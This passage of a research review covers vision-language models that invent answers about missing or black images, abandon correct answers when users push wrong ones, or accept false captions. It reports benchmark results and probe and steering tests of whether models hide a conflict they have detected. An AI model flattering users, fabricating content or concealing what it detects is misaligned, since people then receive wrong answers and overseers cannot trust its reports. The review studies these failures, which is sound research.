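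The same problem affects their test of medical diagnoses. They asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a description and "final diagnosis" of each of five kinds of medical image, without attaching one. The model named diseases more often than it reported normal findings or refused to answer, and some of the diseases were urgent, such as heart attacks and skin cancer. But the prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, and asking for a diagnosis suggests that there is something to diagnose. The test shows how the model responds to a missing scan when prompted this way, but not how much of its tendency to diagnose disease is independent of the prompt.

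*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method against mirage and extends the term to blank and unrelated images. When a real image is present, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model relied on it, so *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares each answer with the one the model gives without the image.

### Correct answers without images

A mirage can also be correct. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images and defined

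mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Each model averaged 70 to 80 percent. Results on individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 percent, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

Lucky guesses inflate this ratio. On a balanced yes-or-no test, a model with 80 percent accuracy would get a mirage score of 62.5 percent by guessing at random whenever the image was missing. But random guessing can't fully explain accuracy without images. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images with up to five options per question, GPT-5.1 got 44 percent right without images and 61.5 percent with them. Random guessing among five options would give 20 percent.

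The wording of the questions evidently gives away many answers. To test this, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from that benchmark, it beat the leading VLMs and outscored radiologists by more than 10 percent on average.

GPT-5.1 did worse on three benchmarks when it was told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that behaves as though it has an image draws on patterns it doesn't use when openly guessing. That is possible, but the model also had to explain its choice when guessing, so the two conditions differed in more than one way.

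High accuracy can hide a model's tendency to accept claims the image does not support. A model that accepts every presupposition without checking it will still score well on questions whose presuppositions are true.

### Black images and four types of response

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, examined what happens inside nine open models when a black image replaces the photograph. They asked each model 1,000 questions about objects, positions, counts and everyday reasoning, then sorted the 9,000 model-question pairs with three tests, applied in order.

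1. Does the black picture make sentences such as "The image is completely black" much more probable? The cut-off is a factor of about 4.5 per token.
2. Does it substantially change the probabilities of the words in the model's answer?
3. Does the model answer the question anyway, or does it refuse or point out that the picture is black?

| Response type | Black picture registers? | Answer probabilities change? | What the model does | Share, % |
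|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual blindness | No | Not considered | Nearly always answers | 5.6 |
| Language shortcut | Yes | Little | Usually answers | 18.6 |
| Visual sycophancy | Yes | Yes | Answers | 28.1 |
| Robust refusal | Yes | Yes | Refuses or reports the problem | 47.8 |

Across all four types, the models made up an answer in about 47 percent of the pairs on average, but the rate differed greatly between models.

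| Model | Makes up an answer, % | Visual sycophancy, % | Robust refusal, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46 | 26 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40 | 40 | 55 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1 | 1 | 98 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 46 | 34 | 45 |
| Llama-3.2-90B (tested separately) | 76 | 48 | 17 |
| Pixtral-12B | 91 | 72 | 8 |

The newer Qwen generation almost always refused. Hong and Quan suspect a change in the later stages of training but can't separate it from other changes between generations. Their conclusion that larger models of the same generation make up answers more often holds for Llama but not for Qwen2.5. The larger Qwen2.5 model made up slightly fewer answers than the smaller one, though the share that met the definition of visual sycophancy rose. Both of the largest models ran in a compressed 4-bit form, which complicates the comparison.

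A model that declines to answer questions about a black image may still accept a question's false presuppositions. When Hong and Quan substituted an unrelated photograph, in 14 percent of cases Qwen3-VL-32B still asserted the presence of objects that the question implied but the photograph lacked. Pixtral-12B did so in 54 percent.

A model may also fail to notice that an image is missing. In *OneScene-Bench*, Suhas, Das and colleagues (2026) removed the images from 1,300 questions about scenes photographed from two angles, and Qwen3-VL-32B refused none of them. They told the model to give only an answer, which may have discouraged refusals, but Gemma-4-31B refused 593 of 600 questions about consistency and distance under similar instructions. It refused only 21 of 700 counting questions, so how often it refused depended heavily on the task. In ClueProbe, GPT-6.1 Terra abstained far more often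 with a black clip than with no video, perhaps because a black clip gave it something to describe.

### "Visual sycophancy" without user pressure

Hong and Quan call the behaviour sycophancy because the model registers that the picture is black and still gives the kind of answer a user would expect. But nobody in their experiment asserts an answer, objects to one or expresses a preference. In a footnote, they say they don't mean the model is seeking approval, and they suggest "visual akrasia" as an alternative, after the philosophical term for acting against one's better judgement.

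Most of these answers are closer to hallucinations in origin, since the model supplies the content itself. The term also implies more about the model's inner workings than the tests establish. A black picture measurably changes the model's internal state, but Hong and Quan don't show that this change affects whether the model answers. Human annotators checked 25 answers in this category and found that 20 gave no sign that anything was wrong with the picture.

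Earlier versions of the paper reported visual sycophancy at 75.9 percent and robust refusal at zero. Those versions compared the probability of the model's own response with that of a fixed refusal sentence. A model's own response is nearly always more probable, even when it is a refusal, so the test mislabelled 4,299 refusals as sycophancy. The corrected figure for visual sycophancy is 28.1 percent.

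### What a hallucination score reveals

Suppose three models each judge 100 unsupported and 100 contradicted claims. U and C are again the percentages of unsupported and contradicted claims that each model accepts. The two scores are accepted claims as a share of all 200, one under the broad definition and one under the narrow definition.

| Invented model | U | C | Broad score, % | Narrow score, % | U − C |
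|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | 60 | 5 | 32.5 | 2.5 | 55 |
| Reversed | 5 | 60 | 32.5 | 30 | −55 |
| Careful | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |

The asymmetric model gets the same broad score as the reversed model and the same narrow score as the careful one, so neither score alone can identify it. Comparing the two scores for the same answers reveals the asymmetry. The asymmetric model's scores differ by 30 percent of 200, or 60 unsupported claims.

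A very low broad score is enough to show that the asymmetry is small. If the score is 3 percent on this test, the model accepted at most 6 of the 200 claims, so its asymmetry can't exceed 6 points. A high score is much less informative because real hallucination scores also count unsupported denials. For example, under ClueProbe's plain prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B denied or replaced most unsupported suggestions instead of abstaining, so a strict broad score would count nearly all of those answers as hallucinations.

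Scores from tests that only ask for a description are even less informative about this pattern, because the model is given no claim to accept. A model might describe photographs accurately and still agree with whatever a user adds, or embellish its own descriptions and be strict about other people's claims. To measure both behaviors, annotators would need to record whether the image contradicts each statement or leaves it open, and whether the statement was already in the input. In the example from Mickus and colleagues, the black sheep would then count as an accepted claim and the grazing as an invention.

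## How the pattern differs from sycophancy

A model can accept a claim from its input for different reasons. Suppose a user says that the kettle in a photograph was a wedding present, and the model agrees. This may be sycophancy, in which a model defers to the user by shifting its answer toward what they have said or seem to want, at the expense of accuracy. Or the model may accept any claim that the photograph doesn't contradict.

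### Changing the source and the pressure

If a model accepts unsupported claims out of deference, its acceptance rate should depend on who makes the claim and how insistently. If it instead accepts claims because the image does not contradict them, it should accept a claim as readily from a software-generated caption as from a person. The table gives acceptance rates, in percent, for three invented models.

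| Invented model | Unsupported, caption | Unsupported, insistent user | Contradicted, caption | Contradicted, insistent user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats silence as consent | 60 | 60 | 5 | 5 |
| Deferential | 5 | 60 | 5 | 60 |
| Both | 60 | 90 | 5 | 60 |

A test that used only unsupported claims from an insistent user would give the first two models the same score.

A careful model would also trust the kettle's owner more than captioning software. Varying how hard the owner insists is a cleaner test for sycophancy, because insisting adds little evidence. Suppose one kettle in 20 was a wedding present, and the owner's saying that this one was multiplies the odds by 9. The probability rises from 0.05 to 0.32. If the owner repeats the claim until it has been made three times, and the model treats each statement as independent evidence, the probability rises to 0.97, although the repetitions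 add no new information.

Most sycophancy tests start with questions that a model answers correctly, then count how often a user's disagreement changes the answer. The image has to contain the right answer, so it nearly always contradicts the user's claim. These tests can show how models respond to people, but they rarely include claims that the image neither supports nor contradicts.

### The first benchmark

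*Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduced MM-SY, the first sycophancy benchmark for VLMs. It has 150 multiple-choice questions for each of ten tasks, such as counting, naming a colour or recognising a sport. After the model answers correctly, the user asks it, in one of three tones, to answer again and choose a particular wrong option. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed, averaged over the ten tasks, for five of the ten models.

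| Model | Suggestion | Polite objection | Blunt rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 46 | 35 | 34 |
| InstructBLIP | 87 | 26 | 94 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 99 | 95 | 90 |
| Gemini | 50 | 50 | 79 |
| GPT-4V | 31 | 31 | 57 |

Blunt rejection affected Gemini and GPT-4V much more than a suggestion did, as deference predicts, but it affected BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5 less. Repeating the request for up to five rounds raised the rate by less than 5 points in three open models, although LLaVA-1.5's rate was already close to the maximum.

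These models are now several generations old, and the test also mixes sycophancy with instruction-following. Because the user asks for a specific option, a model may choose it only to follow the instruction.

### A flat statement beats an appeal to authority

In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested newer models that reason before they answer: GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Mistral Small 4 and Grok 4.2. The questions covered clock faces, pathology images, mathematical figures and photographs designed to reveal stereotypes. For each question that a model had answered correctly, the user promoted a wrong answer in one of five ways. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer, averaged across the five.

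| How the user promotes the wrong answer | With the question, % | After the model has answered, % |
|---|---|---|
| States it flatly | 58 | 52 |
| Claims authority | 45 | 35 |
| Says that others agree | 40 | 41 |
| Presents it as a belief | 30 | 33 |
| Stresses their confidence | 24 | 24 |

The flat statement worked best, even though it includes no information about the speaker. If models deferred mainly to status or insistence, claiming authority or stressing confidence should have worked better. The models seem instead to treat the statement as information about the problem. However, the messages also differ in other ways. "I believe" signals that the speaker could be wrong, and stressing confidence may draw attention to a disagreement. When Islam and colleagues tried three more wordings of each message, the flat statement and the claim of authority remained the most effective, but the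 order of the weaker messages was less certain.

The models differed more than the averages show. A flat statement sent with the question changed 79 percent of GPT-5.4-Mini's answers and 31 percent of Gemini's. When the user objected only after the model had answered, the average share of answers changed across the five messages fell from 37 to 11 percent for Grok but rose from 40 to 51 percent for Claude.

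Islam and colleagues also had language models judge which of five stages of reasoning failed first: reading the image, working out the answer, expressing doubt, acknowledging the user's belief, or committing to an answer. On clock faces, the reading of the image usually changed first, so the tested models often attributed the user's claim to the image as well as accepting it. These labels are less reliable than the counts of changed answers because annotators agreed on them less often.

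A second test also separates insistence from claimed expertise. For ConText-VQA in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) took 920 questions that all eleven of their models answered correctly. They sent each model one message defending a wrong answer. The message insisted on the answer, argued for it with false descriptions of the image, added a claim of expertise, or used emotional language. Accuracy fell from 100 to 52 percent on average.

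GPT-4o kept 26 percent of its correct answers when the user only insisted, but 80 to 87 percent with the other three messages. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a smaller gap in the same direction. Gemini 2.5 Flash did the opposite, keeping 59 percent when the user only insisted and 11 to 23 percent otherwise. A long argument contains more false details for a model to notice but also more false evidence for it to accept, which may explain why the effect differed in direction between models. Adding a claim of expertise to the argument didn't make it more persuasive on average, since models kept 51 percent of their answers with the claim and 44 percent without it.

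Some models do respond to the claimed source. Aranya and Desai (2026), in *To Agree or To Be Right?*, challenged correct answers about medical images with a false correction attributed to a senior radiologist, a panel of five radiologists or a professional guideline. LLaVA-Med kept its answer in 22 to 37 percent of cases against the lone radiologist, depending on the dataset, but in only 3 to 5 percent against the panel. A careful listener would also give five experts more weight than one. Every correction cited one of these sources, so the test can't show how much the experts' status added.

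### When the image is hard to read

A model that can't make out an image has little evidence to check a user's claim against, so tests that separate easy images from hard ones come closer to measuring how models respond to unsupported claims. In *PENDULUM*, Rahman, Anwar and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,003 questions about six kinds of image and added a right or wrong hint to each, such as "I see 4 bananas here" for a picture with two. They expected hints to influence models more on difficult images. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with a wrong hint, no hint and a right hint.

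| Kind of image | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen-VL-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs taken for the test | 74 / 74 / 81 | 59 / 73 / 80 |
| Camouflaged objects | 69 / 69 / 70 | 43 / 48 / 57 |
| Confusing perspectives | 69 / 70 / 69 | 54 / 56 / 66 |
| Text in images | 83 / 82 / 85 | 77 / 79 / 82 |
| Images from older datasets | 62 / 70 / 89 | 45 / 69 / 90 |
| Puzzles | 34 / 61 / 98 | 3 / 43 / 100 |

Camouflage and odd perspectives didn't have the expected effect. Wrong hints lowered Qwen's score by 2 to 5 points on those images and by 14 on the photographs taken for the test. The drop was much larger on puzzles, such as one that asks for the number of the parking space under a car, which the viewer has to work out. Qwen gave the user's answer to nearly every puzzle, whether it was right or wrong. A careful viewer would reject the wrong hint because the image contains the answer, but Qwen responded as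 if the image were illegible.

Gemini also relied heavily on the hints for puzzles. The published table lists the same accuracy for GPT-5 with wrong hints as without hints in all six categories, which looks like a copying error. By a separate measure, wrong hints appear to have turned 5 percent of all GPT-5's answers from right to wrong, compared with 8 percent for Gemini and 17 percent for Qwen.

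Difficulty may also explain why Islam and colleagues found the most sycophancy on pathology images. Those questions were all yes-or-no, and the models got only 53 to 66 percent right before any pressure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 94 of 150. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest, and half its guesses were right, then it knew 38 and guessed 112, so 56 of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Changing one of those guesses because a user disagrees is different from abandoning what the image shows.

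Guessing can't explain all the concessions, though. When the user objected after an answer, Claude conceded ground in its reasoning on 96 percent of these questions. Even if it conceded on all 56 that it guessed right, it must also have conceded on about 34 of the 38 it knew.

Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, varied the image quality. The user offered opinions, most hedged with "but I'm really not sure". Reducing images to a sixteenth of their resolution raised the share of changed answers by 1.4 to 3.7 percentage points in the three models tested at that level. The effect is small, and the measure also counts changes from a wrong answer to the right one. Replacing the image with a sentence that stated the answer had a larger effect, lowering the share of changed answers from 8.7 to 2.1 percent for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 12.4 to 7.5 percent for GPT-4o.

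The same study shows that models adopt users' right and wrong opinions at different rates. Qwen2-VL-7B adopted the user's wrong answer on 13 percent of the questions it had answered correctly, and the user's right answer on 34 percent of those it had got wrong. Deference alone would make these rates about equal. The model apparently changed its answer more readily when its own evidence was weak, as cue combination predicts.

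In each of these tests, at least some viewers could determine the answer from the image. *Tone Matters* (2026) uses images that lack the requested information and increases the pressure in the prompt, but this is pressure to give some answer rather than to agree with a particular claim.

### False text without a user

Text can also mislead a model when no user expresses an opinion. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, call this "contextual sycophancy". They paired each of 499 pictures of strange scenes with a false sentence describing what someone would normally expect, presented as accompanying text such as a caption or retrieved passage. GPT-5.1 answered 26 percent of the questions correctly when given only the image and 8 percent when the false text was added, despite an instruction to prioritize the image.

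This result doesn't generalise well. The other five models scored 6 to 44 points higher with the false text than without it. The extra instruction to trust the image may explain part of that gain, since the image-only prompt lacked it. When GPT-4o rewrote Gemini's false text for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68 percent.

GPT-5.1 was more accurate with weak or moderate versions of the false text than with no text, and much less accurate with the more forceful original. The versions also differed in detail, so either force or detail could be responsible. Because no person was pressing the claim, a stronger response to forceful wording isn't proof of deference to a person.

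Scores also depended on when the models received the false text. In one procedure, GPT-5.1 first described the image and then answered in a second step that included the false text. It scored 64 percent when the text appeared in both steps and 84 percent when it appeared only in the second. The text seems to have changed what the model reported seeing as well as how it weighed the evidence. For Kimi K2.5, however, withholding the text from the first step lowered the score from 64 to 59 percent.

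### Errors by a partner

A partner in a shared task differs from both a user to please and a caption from an unknown source. The partner may also have seen something the model hasn't, so trusting it is often reasonable.

*Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026) classifies the failures of simulated robot teams. In a living-room task, some teams failed after a robot presented correct evidence, a teammate disputed it, and the team settled on the wrong claim. This was the main cause in 47 percent of the failed runs with GPT-5.6 luna and 71 percent with Grok 4.3. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, teams more often ignored the evidence. In the kitchen and bedroom tasks, teams usually failed because no robot had obtained or shared the evidence. These percentages cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often a robot gave in to a mistaken teammate overall.

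*Communicating about Space* (2026) describes two copies of Gemini 3 Pro that see different views of the same room. One overlooks a second desk, and the pair never recovers from the mistake. The cause may be trust in the partner or the lack of the other view. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) found that, in a task where a helper guides a worker through chat, people tended to correct mistakes while the AI model was "more accepting of what is presented". This acceptance could likewise come from deference or from having no evidence against the partner's statement.

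### The same sentence from two sources

Lyu and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the source test. They planted false statements in a model's own reasoning, then moved the same sentences into the user's message. The table gives the percentage of questions about everyday scenes that the models still answered correctly.

| Model | False statement in its own reasoning | Same statement from the user |
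|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | 17 | 64 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 15 | 62 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 84 | 37 |

Deference to users would produce Gemma's result. Kimi-VL and ERNIE show the reverse, so deference can't explain most of their errors. They seem to accept text in their own reasoning, which usually continues earlier correct steps. The source of a claim clearly matters, but models differ in which source they accept more readily.

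Changing the wording had a similar effect. Starting the planted statement with "Looking at the image" made nearly every model less likely to recover. The phrase contains no evidence but suggests that the model has already looked. Presenting the statement as a condition of the problem lowered InternVL3.5-8B's recovery rate by 40 points and raised Kimi-VL's by 38.

Weak evidence explains only part of the problem, because even on questions that a model had answered with a probability above 0.99, it recovered only 48 percent of the time on average. When a written description replaced the image, recovery on everyday scenes rose from 50 to 86 percent. With images, recovery was also higher for charts (69 percent) and mathematics (78 percent) than for everyday scenes. Lyu and colleagues suggest that this is because a false number in a chart leads to an odd result, whereas a wrong wall colour is as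 plausible as the right one.

That would fit a model that looks for conflicts without using the image. But all these statements contradicted the image, so a model whose only error was accepting claims the image neither supports nor contradicts would have rejected them. Inserting an unsupported statement, such as one about a wedding present, in the reasoning and then in the user's message would test that explanation directly.

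### Does the model conceal a conflict it has detected?

A model could detect that a claim is false and still agree with it. In *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*, Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026) called this idea the "sycophancy mask" and tested it with chest X-rays. They gave four older models pairs of X-rays and reports, and asked whether each image supported its report, contradicted it or was inconclusive. Some pairs combined a normal X-ray with an abnormal report, and others did the reverse.

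No model answered "contradicts". Qwen2-VL answered "supports" for at least 99 percent of the mismatched pairs, and InternVL2-8B for 79 to 99 percent. The two LLaVA models often failed to give a usable answer. These results are strong evidence against the claim that models reliably reject contradictions. Qwen2-VL accepted nearly all the contradicted reports, so its asymmetry on this task could be at most about 1 point, even if it accepted every unsupported one.

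Eldagla and colleagues then used three tests to look for a hidden contradiction.

- They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell matched from mismatched pairs using a model's internal values. If it succeeds, those values contain some information about the mismatch.
- They computed the average difference between the internal values for mismatched and matched pairs, then added it to the model's values as it answered. This is called steering. If the model is suppressing a contradiction, a stronger internal signal might bring it out.
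- They removed the "inconclusive" option, so that a model using it to avoid disagreement would have to choose a side.

The probe's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random mismatched pair as more suspicious than a random matched one, was 0.64 to 0.65. Guessing would score 0.5. Steering never made InternVL2-8B answer "contradicts", but it raised the share of "inconclusive" answers from 8.5 to 16.9 percent. Without the "inconclusive" option, the model answered "contradicts" for 0 to 3 percent of mismatched pairs and 1.3 percent of matched ones. It also gave slightly less attention to the image when the report didn't match. Eldagla and colleagues conclude that the model registers a mismatch as uncertainty and isn't concealing a contradiction.

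The probe result has a serious weakness, because the probe may not have detected any conflict between image and text. The study paired 257 normal X-rays with abnormal reports and 481 abnormal X-rays with normal reports. The 738 matched pairs are apparently the same X-rays with their true reports. If so, 65 percent of the mismatched pairs contain a normal report, compared with 35 percent of the matched pairs, and a probe that detected only whether the report was normal would score 0.65. Eldagla and colleagues say future work should include a test with text alone, which would reveal this problem.

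The other two tests also have limits. The steering direction comes from the same unbalanced groups, so it may partly represent normal reports. The reported percentages would also fit a sample of only 59 cases, in which "inconclusive" would have risen by five answers. Forcing a choice between "supports" and "contradicts" could change little because InternVL2-8B had rarely chosen "inconclusive" before. A model trained to avoid disagreement might also avoid "contradicts" when the only alternative is "supports".

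These tests found no hidden contradiction, but they don't establish that the model was uncertain. InternVL2-8B mostly gave a firm "supports", and the spread of its output probabilities didn't distinguish matched from mismatched pairs. It may have failed to detect the conflict. Checking whether it could tell a normal X-ray from an abnormal one without a report would help settle this. The results also come from one medical task, and only one model went through the steering and forced-choice tests.

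Experiments by Islam and colleagues also provide some evidence against concealment. If newer models worked out the right answer but gave the user's answer to please the user, their written reasoning and final answers should often disagree. But the sycophancy rates for the two differed by only about 1 percentage point on average. Restoring a model's original reasoning, with the user's message still present, corrected 79 percent of the wrong answers on mathematical figures but only 31 percent on pathology images. So the reasoning usually changes along with the answer. But written reasoning may omit some of what happens inside a network, so these results don't rule out concealment.

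### Fewer hallucinations, more sycophancy

A model that rarely hallucinates can still be sycophantic. In Aranya and Desai's medical tests, Qwen3-VL-8B had the lowest hallucination score of six models on all three datasets, but it abandoned every correct answer under pressure. IDEFICS2-8B hallucinated more but kept 30 percent of its correct answers under pressure on one radiology dataset. Aranya and Desai suggest that training a model to follow instructions closely may make it both more accurate and easier to sway.

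Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, less hallucination tended to accompany more sycophancy, with a rank correlation of −0.53. The scoring probably exaggerates this relationship. Confident models tend to do well on the hallucination score, which is based on how uncertain a model's output is when the image is blurred. They tend to do badly on the sycophancy score because it counts abandoned answers and gives more weight to those the model had been confident about. Using the plain share of abandoned answers instead weakens the correlation to about −0.35, which could easily be chance with 18 points, and the points aren't independent because they come from only six models.

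LLaVA-1.5 is an exception, with the highest hallucination score on all three datasets and almost no resistance to pressure. Hallucination and yielding to pressure can therefore occur together or separately. A developer who chose among these models by hallucination score alone would have picked Qwen3-VL, which never kept a correct answer when a user cited an expert to dispute it.

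## Why models fail to withhold agreement, and what helps

A VLM may agree that a red kettle was a wedding present, even though the photograph doesn't show whether it was, for several reasons. The model may have no internal signal that distinguishes a photograph that settles a claim from one that leaves it open. It may have such a signal that doesn't affect its answer. Or training may have rewarded it for answering and never for saying that the photograph doesn't settle the claim. More than one of these can be true, since a lack of reward for abstaining could explain why a signal goes unused. The choice of remedy depends on the cause, because a prompt may bring out an existing signal but can't create one.

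### Using evidence without noticing when it is missing

Models can usually use the evidence in an image or video, but that is different from noticing when evidence is missing. In ClueProbe, Zhang and colleagues found 178 answerable questions that none of the ten models got right without the video. With the video, the models answered 75 to 97 percent correctly.

Kim, Song and Lim (2026), in *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, tested whether a model's reliance on the relevant part of an image indicates that the question is answerable. They gave InstructBLIP 2,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, then covered the part of each image that the question was about and measured how far the model's confidence in its original answer fell. It fell by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.03 when they covered a random area of the same size, so the model was relying on the relevant part.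 But the size of the drop distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions no better than guessing (AUC 0.50). A model asked who gave the couple the kettle might likewise rely heavily on the kettle, although the kettle doesn't show who gave it.

Kim and colleagues also tested the model's confidence, the match between question and image, and classifiers trained on the model's internal values. None had an AUC above 0.55. This is the best evidence that a model can lack any usable signal of missing evidence, but the model, InstructBLIP, dates from 2023, and the questions come from UNK-VQA, a benchmark that mixes several problems. Only 23 percent of its unanswerable questions are labeled as missing information from the image, while 35 percent are labeled as hard to understand. This mixture could obscure a signal specific to missing evidence.

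### What a probe shows

Most of the evidence that models have a signal they don't use comes from probes trained on their internal values. If a probe can separate answerable from unanswerable questions, those values differ between the two groups. But the difference may not reflect missing evidence, and the model may not use it.

*From Knowing to Abstaining* shows how easily a probe can succeed for the wrong reason. On the MM-UPD benchmark, a probe given the questions and answer options but not the images was right 90 percent of the time, because the wording revealed the labels. A probe can also miss information that a different classifier might have found.

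To avoid such clues, the same study built a set of 1,852 questions about unedited photographs and removed those whose wording gave away the label. A probe given only the question then predicted the label no better than chance. The study compared how models behave when asked a question directly and when asked whether it is answerable.

| Models | Abstain on unanswerable questions when answering, % | Call unanswerable questions unanswerable when asked, % | Call answerable questions unanswerable when asked, % |
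|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models | 11 | 78 | 23 |
| Three closed models | 16 | 95 | 32 |

The last column shows that some of the improvement comes from a general tendency to answer "unanswerable". But the models rejected unanswerable questions about three times as often as answerable ones, so they could distinguish the two to a considerable extent.

The study found the direction in Qwen2.5-VL-3B's internal values that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions when the model was judging answerability. The same direction separated them almost as well when the model was about to answer, with an AUC of 0.90 compared with 0.92. Information about whether a question was answerable was therefore available before the model began an unsupported answer.

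### Missing endings and impossible questions

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) looked for the same gap in simulated physics videos. Each of its 1,404 pairs has an answerable and an unanswerable version. In some unanswerable versions, a wall hides the outcome or the clip stops too early, such as before tumbling dice come to rest. Others keep the complete video but make the question itself unanswerable. The table shows how often some of the 16 models abstained under a prompt that didn't mention abstaining.

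| Model | Ending cut off, % | Impossible question, % | Outcome behind a wall, % | Question about an unobservable detail, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25 | 70 | 15 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 55 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 | 65 | 0.4 | 6 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 13 | 82 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 60 | 64 | 11 | 41 |

The Gemini and Qwen models abstained 3 to 25 times as often on impossible questions as on videos with missing endings. For Gemma, the two rates were nearly equal. With the walls, the difference was usually much smaller.

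The questions probably explain this. The impossible ones contain a false premise, such as a ball of a colour that isn't in the video, so they resemble contradicted claims. The questions paired with the walls ask about details that the complete video doesn't show, so both columns for the walls concern missing evidence. Asymmetric skepticism would produce a large gap in one case and a small one in the other. However, a model can reject some impossible questions, such as one about the weight of a colour, without watching the video. The models were also answering questions rather than judging claims.

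Pramono and colleagues examined about 100 unwarranted answers from each of six models. Depending on the model, 87 to 99 percent of these answers described things that weren't in the video, rather than just predicting how the dice would land.

### A signal that persists when the model makes something up

Pramono and colleagues trained probes on one kind of missing evidence and tested them on another. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe trained on the walls had an AUC of 0.91 on impossible questions about complete videos. Those videos have no added wall, so the probe can't have been detecting one. AUCs for other combinations ranged from 0.57 to 0.88. All these figures are somewhat inflated, because each comes from whichever of the network's 37 layers did best on the test data.

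The most informative test used only the unanswerable cases that the model had answered anyway. The same combination still had an AUC of 0.87, so the signal was present even when the model made up an answer.

To test whether the signal affects behaviour, Pramono and colleagues steered Qwen3-VL-8B toward the internal values typical of unanswerable cases while it processed answerable ones. Abstention rose from 11 to 60 percent under a prompt that allowed "I don't know", but only from 0 to 1 percent under the plain prompt, as though the plain prompt had prevented abstention. In LLaVA-NeXT-Video, abstention rose from 13 to about 50 percent even under the plain prompt. These results show that the signal can influence the answer, although making a model refuse answerable questions isn't an improvement. The chest X-ray experiment by Eldagla and colleagues gave a weaker result, since steering increased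 "inconclusive" answers but never produced "contradicts".

Models sometimes express doubt in their reasoning but don't act on it when they answer. Saadat and colleagues noticed models that called a question unanswerable while reasoning and then gave a confident wrong answer. In TRAPSBench, the version of Qwen3-VL that reasons first often expressed doubt that its final answer left out, and it abstained less than the version that doesn't reason (29 percent compared with 38). Reasoning increased abstention in Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the effect probably depends on how developers trained the model to reason.

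### A blue banana that the model calls yellow

VLMs can also answer from expectation when the image shows otherwise. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed ten VLMs pictures of familiar things in unusual colours, such as a blue banana, and asked for the colour. Some models gave the object's usual colour (yellow, for the banana) for up to 43 percent of the pictures.

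The researchers measured how much each model's internal values differed between the blue banana and an ordinary yellow one. The difference was about as large when the model wrongly followed its expectation as when it reported the colour correctly. Probes also read the colour from early layers equally well in both cases. Replacing the internal values for the altered picture with those for the ordinary one switched 60 to 84 percent of answers from the visible colour to the expected one, so these values affect the answer.

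Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the failure occurs when the network weighs the two colours against each other. Their best predictor of a model's success was the gap between the two colours' scores in the final layer, but this is not very informative because those scores practically are the answer. Steering with the difference between altered and ordinary pictures raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.8 points in three models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports a larger effect from disabling selected attention heads, which changed 68 to 96 percent of the answers that followed expectations and at most 7.5 percent of those that followed the image.

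These results show that a model can encode a contradiction and still accept the contradicted claim. They provide little evidence about unsupported claims, because the network encodes the banana's blue color, but nothing in a photograph of a kettle corresponds to the lack of a receipt.

### Training that a model can satisfy without looking

Ahmed and colleagues trace the problem to the usual training objective, which penalises a model when it gives a low probability to the correct answer. If A is the answer, V the image and Q the question, the best model that ignores the image has a higher average penalty than the best model that uses it, by exactly

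I(A; V | Q)

This quantity, the conditional mutual information, measures how much the image reveals about the answer beyond what the question already reveals. The more predictable the answers are, the less a model gains by using the image. Suppose 95 percent of the bananas in the training pictures are yellow and the rest are green. A model that ignores the image and gives "yellow" a probability of 0.95 has an average penalty of 0.29 bits, compared with 0 for one that always identifies the colour from the image. If the two colours were equally common, the penalty for ignoring the image would be 1 bit.

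The other half of the argument is that ordinary training pairs every question with a suitable image, so the training penalty doesn't depend on how the model would respond to a blank or unrelated one, and the model is never rewarded for declining to answer. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that, when given such an image, the model answers as if it had seen one that would fit the question. The argument probably extends to claims supplied in the prompt. If the background details in training requests are nearly always true, a model is rarely penalized for not checking them.

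They tested the argument by training copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different sets of examples. The error rate below is how often a model answered as if a black or wrong image were the right one.

| Additional training examples | Error rate, % | Declines with the right image, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 2 |
| Right images only | 96 | 0 |
| Right and black images | 61 | 0 |
| Right, black and wrong images | 6 | 22 |
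| Right images with unanswerable questions | 77 | 0.4 |
| Right images with false premises to reject | 74 | 1 |

More training on ordinary examples made the problem much worse, as the argument predicts. Part of the increase in errors may come from learning to give short answers, because telling the original model to answer directly raised its error rate to 90 percent. The last two rows show that a model that learned to reject false premises about a suitable image didn't learn to notice an unsuitable one.

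### TIDE's two stages

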